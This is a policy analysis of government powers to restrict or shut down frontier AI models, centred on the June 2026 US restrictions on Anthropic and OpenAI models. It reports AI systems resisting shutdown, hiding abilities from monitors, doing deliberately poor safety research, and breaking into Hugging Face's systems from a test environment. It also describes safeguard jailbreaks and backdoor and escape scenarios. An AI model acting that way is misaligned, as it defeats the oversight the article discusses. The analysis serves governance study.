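The act's main gap is that it does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the European market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore hear about a model early, but it cannot recall a model the company has not yet supplied.

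Companies may also respond to such powers by keeping models out of Europe. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU compared with the United States. The figure for the UK, which has no comparable AI law, was 7%, so the AI Act probably doesn't explain all of the European delays.

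### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House on July 23, 2026. It would give shutdown powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cyber defence agency CISA. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft dated July 13 on Lieu's website, covers models developed with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies to companies that operate such a model, offer it to others through an online service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

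The department would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. The updates matter because the revenue test could exempt a new company in its first year of sales, however capable its model. Open-weight models may also be exempt, since it is unclear whether a developer that only publishes a file for download is offering a service.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an older version. It would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, too. These provisions are sensible because a company that has practised moving a hospital to an older model can obey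 an order without cutting off the hospital's access to AI.

The power to give orders is narrower than the name suggests. The secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Outside structured testing, any of these would count:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
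- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Congressman Ted Lieu's office described the bill differently in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), writing that the secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the draft, the ability to cause harm is not enough for such an order. The draft uses the phrase "credible risk" in the part about what companies must be able to do, but not in the part about what the secretary may order.

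The list is also too broad in places. The last item sets no minimum level of harm, so it could cover a customer service program that gives refunds against its instructions. If GPT-6 Astra's quietly poor work on safety research counted as concealing an action from a monitor, the secretary could have ordered measures against a product with very many users. The draft requires any order to be proportionate, but the secretary decides whether it is.

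Once it receives an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then verifies this, by inspection if necessary. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The order stays in force while the request is pending. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The draft sets no date on which the order expires.

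Press accounts of the penalties differ because the draft sets two maximums. The ordinary maximum is $2 million a day, which applies to violations such as failing to build the shut-off. Violating the emergency provisions, including by ignoring an order, could cost up to $20 million a day, the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The department must give notice and the chance of a hearing before it imposes either penalty. In the earlier invented example, a company lost $10 million for each day that its model was off the market. The company would save money by defying an order if the penalty were $2 million a day, but not if it were $20 million.

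PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as being in committee. Like the House reporting bill, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The British shutdown amendment

In the UK, supporters of a shutdown power tried to add it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed that regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems they run. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the text, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and MPs from several parties supported the proposal.

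The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer network, that an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. This trigger is better than the American one because the minister can act on a reasonable belief, without waiting for deaths, and because trivial misbehaviour does not count. But a compromise must already have happened, and the AI system must already be available to many people in the UK or to essential services.

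Data centre operators would have to have the equipment to carry out a shutdown order, maintain secure communication channels with the minister, and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. Breaking these requirements would be a crime. It makes sense to direct such an order at operators because they can cut the power whether or not the developer cooperates. But switching off a whole data centre would also switch off everything else it runs, which might include a hospital's records system.

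Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons and take steps to arrange a debate. When officials step in to enforce the rules, for instance by closing a building, the amendment also provides for written notice and a right to go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation. These two protections do not cover the original shutdown order, though an operator could probably still challenge it through ordinary judicial review. The amendment sets no time limit on a shutdown.

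The House of Commons debated the proposal on June 16, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). ITPro reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September and called them a "vital safety net", so the earlier proposal evidently did not become part of the bill.

The UK government seemed undecided for a time. On September 4, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. A week later, the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch and said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if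 the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

That is a good argument against relying on a British shutdown to stop a hostile model running abroad, but a weaker one against having the power at all. A model may be running in a British data centre or inside a British power company's systems, and cutting it off there could protect patients and customers even if it kept running in Texas.

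On October 12 Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and was developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later the government proposed its own amendment, to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

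Smith reads the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. Smith objected that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, on October 26. These powers could help the government discover a danger, but requiring tests would not in itself allow it to stop a model.

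Another part of the bill lets ministers give national security directions to regulated organisations. In February, an opposition MP proposed stating expressly that these directions could include disabling software (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). Such a direction could require a water company to disable a dangerous model in its control room while leaving the rest of the data centre running.

### A dangerous model before its release

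The table uses an invented case to show how these powers would work before any harm has occurred. It assumes that legislators have enacted both the American bill and the British amendment. On a Monday, three weeks before launch, a Californian company gives a new model its top risk rating for cyberattack. 300 engineers, including 90 foreign nationals without permanent residence, already use the model. A week later, government testers confirm the rating. Nobody has misused the model, and the company refuses to postpone the launch.

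| Power | Could it stop the engineers' use? | Could it stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Only for the 90 foreign nationals | Only for foreign users, unless the company cannot identify them |
| Defense Production Act | Probably not | Probably not |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Doubtful, even for foreign staff | Perhaps for foreign users, if the threat comes from abroad |
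| EU AI Act | No | Only in Europe, and only once the model is on the market |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, because there has been no incident | No, for the same reason |
| British shutdown amendment | No | No, because no network has been compromised |

Export controls are the only real option before the launch, and a court might strike down the most important part of the order. Even if the order survived, 210 engineers could keep using the model. The government would probably rely on persuasion, which works better when a company fears losing its federal contracts.

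The Kill Switch Act would help only after the model's launch, and not necessarily soon after. If criminals used the model to attack hospitals, the secretary might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage, because the other three kinds of incident involve a model misbehaving on its own. The secretary could act sooner if the model resisted a shutdown.

Congress could close most of this gap by changing the bill to let the secretary act on a credible risk of severe harm, which the draft already mentions elsewhere, and to cover models that a company uses only internally. For an unreleased model, the first order could be limited to postponing the launch and restricting internal use to the staff needed to study and repair the model. Covering internal models matters more for loss of control, because a model that is helping to build its successor may never go on sale.

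### Preventing political misuse

A power to act before harm occurs is easier to abuse, because officials can always say that the danger was real and that they prevented it. A government that dislikes a company could call its model dangerous while sparing an equally capable model from a friendlier rival. American developers have some reason to worry about this, because the June letter went to the same company that the government had tried to label a supply-chain risk, an attempt that Lawfare calls "legally dubious". This does not prove that the June order was political, but the letter was confidential and contained little explanation, so outsiders had no good way to find out.

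Before acting, or within a day in an extreme emergency, the official should have to state in writing which ability or behaviour is dangerous, what evidence supports this, and why a milder measure would not be enough. The statement should also explain why the government is not restricting other models with similar abilities, because a political decision would be hardest to defend on that point. The Kill Switch draft requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline, so a secretary could send it months later. The seven-day deadline in Sobel's amendment would be better. Officials could put details of unrepaired flaws in a secret annex for the court and a few legislators.

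The export letter, the Kill Switch draft and the British amendment set no time limits. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which covers emergencies in general, emergency regulations expire after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. The government can make new ones, but it has to justify them again. The act also applies to an emergency that is "about to occur", so a government can have the power to act early without having it indefinitely. A 30-day limit would suit many AI restrictions too.

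Court review has to be fast to protect companies. If an order lasts 30 days and the court takes 90 to rule, the company loses sales even if it wins. The Kill Switch draft gives the secretary five days to reconsider but sets no deadline for the court. American surveillance law has a better arrangement. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve wiretapping for foreign intelligence without a court order but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let officials act at once and then require the government, not the company, to go to court. Judges could read secret evidence in private and appoint their own technical expert.

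In the invented case, the government would issue its order on the day the testers confirmed the rating and would be in court within a week, about seven days before the planned launch. A judge who thought the order was a mistake could cancel it before the company lost any sales. The damage from an order against a model that millions of people were already using would be much harder to undo, so a company may be better protected when the government acts early.

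Compensation is more debatable. A government that has to pay for unjustified orders will be less tempted to use them against its critics. But officials who fear a bill for hundreds of millions of dollars may hesitate to act on a real danger, especially when the evidence is incomplete. It would be reasonable to compensate a company when a court finds that officials acted in bad faith or ignored the evidence, but not when they made an honest decision that turned out to be wrong.

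## The US restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted frontier models for the first time. On June 12 it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models released three days earlier, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Both episodes were over by July 9, and neither began with a developer's formal risk rating.

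Much of the public account of the Anthropic case comes from officials and company insiders who spoke to reporters anonymously. The firmer evidence is letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, statements by the two companies, and testimony to Congress by Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau BIS.

### The launch of Fable 5

In April, Anthropic released its first Mythos model only to selected companies because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The companies were supposed to repair their own systems before attackers got similar tools. This programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 partners. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June.

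The growing list worried officials. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration approved 111 new organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the June order was not purely a reaction to events after the launch.

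On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and blocked most requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. It said none had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. But CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that the UK institute had found a way past the safeguards within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

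Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. Administration officials say the company failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order on testing, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). That complaint is weak, because the order called only for a voluntary arrangement, which officials had until August to write.

### The shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This account comes from Herrera and Nolan's unnamed sources, and other accounts differ. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a source told Politico the government had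 asked Amazon for its view of the model. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which does not name them. Amazon will not discuss the calls, but Anthropic has confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon's researchers.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote publicly that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close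 to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

The 90 minutes was apparently a deadline for withdrawing the models, set before any legal order existed. It would have expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. The export controls took effect immediately. The letter included a warning of civil and criminal penalties but no detailed explanation of the danger. By about 10 p.m., little more than a day after Jassy's call with Bessent, both models were offline for everyone, including Americans, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

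### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then tried eight less capable models, including two from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If those results are right, foreign spies could have got that particular help from other models despite the order.

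Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had obtained only the kind of help that defenders need every day. This evidence is useful but not fully independent, because Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris the report.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking skills and that Anthropic was not taking it seriously. They had some reason to be cautious. A bypass that has produced only harmless results so far may produce worse ones when somebody spends more time on it, and the report was only a day old, so officials could not have known whether this one would. Anthropic had also said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards.

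That is a good argument for suspending Fable for a few days while testers found out, but a poor one for a licence requirement with no end date. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials also insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government did the same to every company. This seems right, since testers can find some narrow jailbreak in almost any model.

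The order also did not fit the stated danger well. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, yet the letter did not restrict Americans. The main safeguard for Mythos 5 was the vetting of its users, so a flaw in Fable's safeguards was no reason to restrict it. Including Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials were worried about who was on the Glasswing list. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it in their talks. Officials may have had intelligence they could not share, but if so, the public explanation left out an important part of their reasoning.

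### How the Anthropic models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, Herrera and Nolan report. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this had reduced the friction.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. It allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the approved list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version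 with fewer safeguards returned first. This order was sensible because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, and many of those users were repairing important systems.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30. He cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases.

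The repair made Fable less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block harmless coding requests more often and pass them to an older model. Some users also complained that Fable refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, but if it is accurate for the old safeguards, the order is hard to justify on technical grounds. The government does not appear to have published the test results or the standard that Fable had to meet, so another company in the same position would have little idea how to get an order lifted.

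### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Anthropic order. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. The offices had probably made the request by June 24, since Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the limited release that day.

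Nobody had reported a bypass of GPT-5.6's safeguards. Axios' source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI complied and opened a limited preview on June 26. It sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It agreed to the process because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

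CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the government had approved the release, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official who denied that the government had given approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

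The official was right about the executive order, which does not authorise mandatory licensing. In practice, though, developers will feel some pressure to agree to government requests. OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a rival's best models in a day. In July, Kessler told a House committee that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if its maker does not follow the order's voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026).

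The review of GPT-5.6 also missed the risk from OpenAI's internal testing. Two days after the general release, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model began breaking into Hugging Face's systems from inside OpenAI's test environment. Limiting the list of customers could not have prevented this, since no customer was involved.

### How the two restrictions compare

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
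|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding licence requirement, with penalties | Request |
| Evidence the government disclosed | No details in the letter; verbal evidence of a jailbreak | A general comparison with Mythos, from an unnamed source |
| Speed | About a day from Jassy's call to the shutdown | Agreed before the launch |
| Breadth | All foreign nationals on paper, everybody in practice | Everybody except approved partners |
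| Cost to users | Loss of a product already in use, for about 18 days | A 13-day wait for a new product |
| Route back | Negotiation and a new classifier; approved users of Mythos 5 first | More government testing, then general release |

The request to OpenAI had less legal force than the order, but its terms were broader because it also kept GPT-5.6 from most Americans. It still did less damage, because OpenAI's customers had not yet built anything on the model. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it, as Nolan reports. They lost it overnight, though Anthropic's older models kept working.

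However, a request is harder to challenge than an order. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, could ask a court to strike down the June 12 order, but a company that the government kept off OpenAI's list had no order to challenge, no published criteria and no obvious place to appeal. If governments come to prefer quiet requests because they cause less disruption, they will escape most of the checks that apply to formal powers.

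### What prompted the government to act

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its "Critical" level for cyberattack. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete attack on its own. The government asked for the limit anyway, so a rule triggered by a Critical rating would not have led to this restriction.

Officials seem to have used Anthropic's Mythos model as their threshold instead. After the June 12 order, an administration official told Axios that anything at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. This threshold has the advantage of applying to every company, whatever its own framework says. But nobody published a definition of "Mythos level", so developers could not tell in advance whether their models had reached it.

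Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattack, but the company's public warnings about Mythos influenced how officials saw Fable. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. The remark is unfair to a company that was trying to be candid, but other developers may conclude that they should be less frank about their models' dangers. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government.

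In the Anthropic case, Amazon's report appears to have been the immediate cause. Kessler disputed this under questioning, telling the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and the rules did not require them to.

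The dates make Kessler's answer hard to accept in full. If Kessler meant an evaluation of Amazon's findings, the government had about a day to do it. If Kessler meant the pre-launch tests, a source close to Anthropic said the government had not objected to the release at that point. The simplest explanation is that officials were already uneasy about Mythos and Amazon's findings gave them a reason to act.

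Amazon's warning deserved attention because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. But the next report may come from a rival that would gain from a shutdown. Officials therefore need to reproduce a reported bypass themselves, before they act if there is time and otherwise within days.

### Reactions

The restrictions divided the president's allies in the technology industry, and Sacks seemed torn. He defended the Anthropic order, writing that the administration had issued it reluctantly. But after the request to OpenAI, he warned that the country would depart from the president's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the order "cartoonish" and later described the arrangement as an informal licensing regime without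 consistent rules.

Investors worried that government delays would make AI companies less valuable. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build against "a moving target". Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, called the government's involvement "super important" but wanted a better balance between safety and access.

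Critics also feared that the restrictions would help China. Axios cited two evaluations in which Chinese models had already caught up with the best American ones at cybersecurity. The UK institute estimated that open models were several months behind, so a delay of two or three weeks would matter less. But even a short shutdown can persuade customers to keep a second supplier, and some of those will be Chinese.

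The order caused more alarm abroad because it cut off allies as well as adversaries. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, made a similar point about sovereignty. The United States may find it harder to arrange joint responses to AI emergencies if its allies expect to lose access without warning.

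In Congress, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not mean more national security.

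Some critics thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied this. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials were worried about the technology and not just about Anthropic. This evidence is inconclusive, because OpenAI had better relations with the White House and the administration treated it much more gently.

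### Anthropic's new commitments

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four promises. It would give the government earlier access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with access to their safeguards and staff to help the testers. It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It would provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and it would work towards a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

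Anthropic gave no minimum period for the early access and did not say who would decide which models qualify. The second promise may matter more, because the government had already been able to test Fable before its launch. The crisis came when officials heard from Amazon about a bypass and found Anthropic's response dismissive. Prompt reports from Anthropic might have prevented some of the crisis, if officials did not treat every report as grounds for a shutdown.

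### A common scale for bypasses

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a bypass is, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposes to score a bypass on four points:

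- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available;
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

If a bypass scores zero on the first point, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total gives a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level, for example if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it.

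By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything Fable did in Amazon's report, so the June bypass would probably have rated CJS-0. That rating, on Anthropic's own scale, is convenient for the company, but the reasoning behind the comparison with weaker models is sound, because restricting one model does little good if attackers can get the same help from another.

The scale would still be a poor guide to overall danger. Anthropic gives the example of a bypass that gets a model to find a software flaw called Log4Shell. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the bypass would have been serious. Today it would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. In that case, defences have improved too. But if a freely available model learned to attack power stations, a bypass that unlocked the same skill in a commercial model could also rate CJS-0, because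 the skill was already available elsewhere, even if the power stations were still vulnerable. The government would then need to protect the power stations, whatever it did about the commercial model.

A developer that rates the severity of jailbreaks of its own models has the same incentive to choose a low rating as one that rates the models' risk. As an alternative, CNAS had proposed on June 26 that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and judge how serious they are. They would use criteria similar to Anthropic's, but would also consider whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task that the model carries out on its own.

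CNAS would match the response to the severity, from fixing the flaw to checking users' identities and, in the most severe cases, cutting off public access. Anthropic's draft is mainly a guide for developers and does not specify what a government may do at each level. CNAS does not set exact thresholds either, but its process would have addressed the main factual dispute in June. Anthropic had to test only eight other models to support its claim that Fable's help was not unusual. A government team with access to those models could probably have checked the claim within days, giving Lutnick a much better basis for deciding whether to keep Fable offline.

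## Who would respond: command, staff and exercises

The officials who restricted Fable 5 in June acted quickly, but they were improvising. Amazon's warning apparently reached them during a call about something else. The US does not appear to have a published plan that names who receives such a warning, who checks it and who decides how to respond.

### Who holds which job

The table shows who would probably do each job in the US today.

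| Job | Who would probably do it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the warning | Whichever office the company calls, such as the White House, the NSA, CISA or the testing centre CAISSI | No federal law names a recipient |
| Judge it technically | The NSA for hacking; CAISSI and the national laboratories for other dangers | Who has the final say on dangers other than hacking |
| Decide | The president or a senior White House official | Which group prepares the decision |
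| Order the restriction | The Commerce Department, through export controls | Whether the order would survive in court |
| Protect infrastructure | CISA and the agency for each sector, such as the Energy Department for power | How CISA and the Treasury divide the work |
| Inform the public | The White House, with CISA advising operators | Who speaks first, and who checks the facts |

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. They include notifying the government, running drills, agreeing in advance on how to score an incident's severity, and giving outsiders a way to report trouble. Companies that follow this advice will be easier to work with in an emergency, but no law requires them to.

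The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits or oversight. This includes hacking, but also making payments or moving machinery without permission. The agencies also define near misses, but leave a common severity score for future work.

The government's existing scale for cyberattacks would not fill that gap. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes its six levels, from white (unconfirmed or insignificant) to black (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government or lives). The levels appear in a draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which CISA released in December 2024 and has apparently not finished. A model that can break into power grids but has not attacked anyone has no obvious place on this scale,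 although officials have the most time to act before an attack.

Responsibility for infrastructure is also unclear. The June executive order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI companies, infrastructure operators and the government, with support from CISA and other agencies, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). This suits banks, which the Treasury knows well. Hospitals and water companies are more used to dealing with CISA, but CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, the Brennan Center reports. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in May that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers on AI threats, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

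On October 4 President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, so it could probably get decisions quickly. Clayton would be especially useful if a foreign state had stolen a model. But none of the four runs CISA or the Commerce Department, which contains CAISSI and the export-control bureau. Trump also did not say what powers the group would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

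Experts said the White House's AI task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). In November, CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). Better briefings will help if CISA is included in the task force's meetings.

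The UK has a clearer routine for emergencies in general. One department leads on each kind of crisis, and ministers coordinate the response to the most serious ones in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, known as COBR. The science department, which contains the AI Security Institute, would probably lead on a dangerous model, while the National Cyber Security Centre would handle any attack. British officials would therefore spend less time deciding who leads and where to meet, but they would have less influence over the outcome, because most frontier developers are American and the UK has no clear power to stop a model's release.

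### Why outside experts would arrive too late

O'Brien, Williams and colleagues argue in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025) that the US government has too few AI security specialists for a crisis and no way to bring in outsiders within days. The Institute for Law & AI, which wrote the report with two other organisations, estimates that the government's testing centre has slightly over 20 staff. Keeping one desk occupied day and night takes just over four people working 40 hours a week, so the whole centre could staff fewer than five desks, even if it did nothing else. The report lists eight kinds of expertise that a crisis might require, from tracing contaminated data to removing hidden backdoors. Keeping one specialist of each kind on duty at all times would take about 34 people.

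The report describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years:

- a public model works out secret details of US spy satellites from open sources;
- a military warning system raises false alarms and hides its reasoning;
- a hostile state activates a backdoor in an AI system that protects power grids;
- an American cyber-espionage agent escapes during a test and spreads;
- hackers steal and publish the weights of a model with strong biological design skills;
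- an attacker gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to create a new pathogen;
- a drug company's agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to get it into a reservoir.

In the power grid case, a foreign adversary invades a US ally and triggers the backdoor at the same time, so the defensive AI stops flagging certain attempts to probe the grid's controls. The operators become suspicious about a week after the invasion. Leaving the AI running may help the attackers, but if the operators switch it off, they lose their shared view of threats across the network. Ordinary cyber specialists find no malware, because the fault is in the model. The government needs people available that week who can look for a backdoor in a model.

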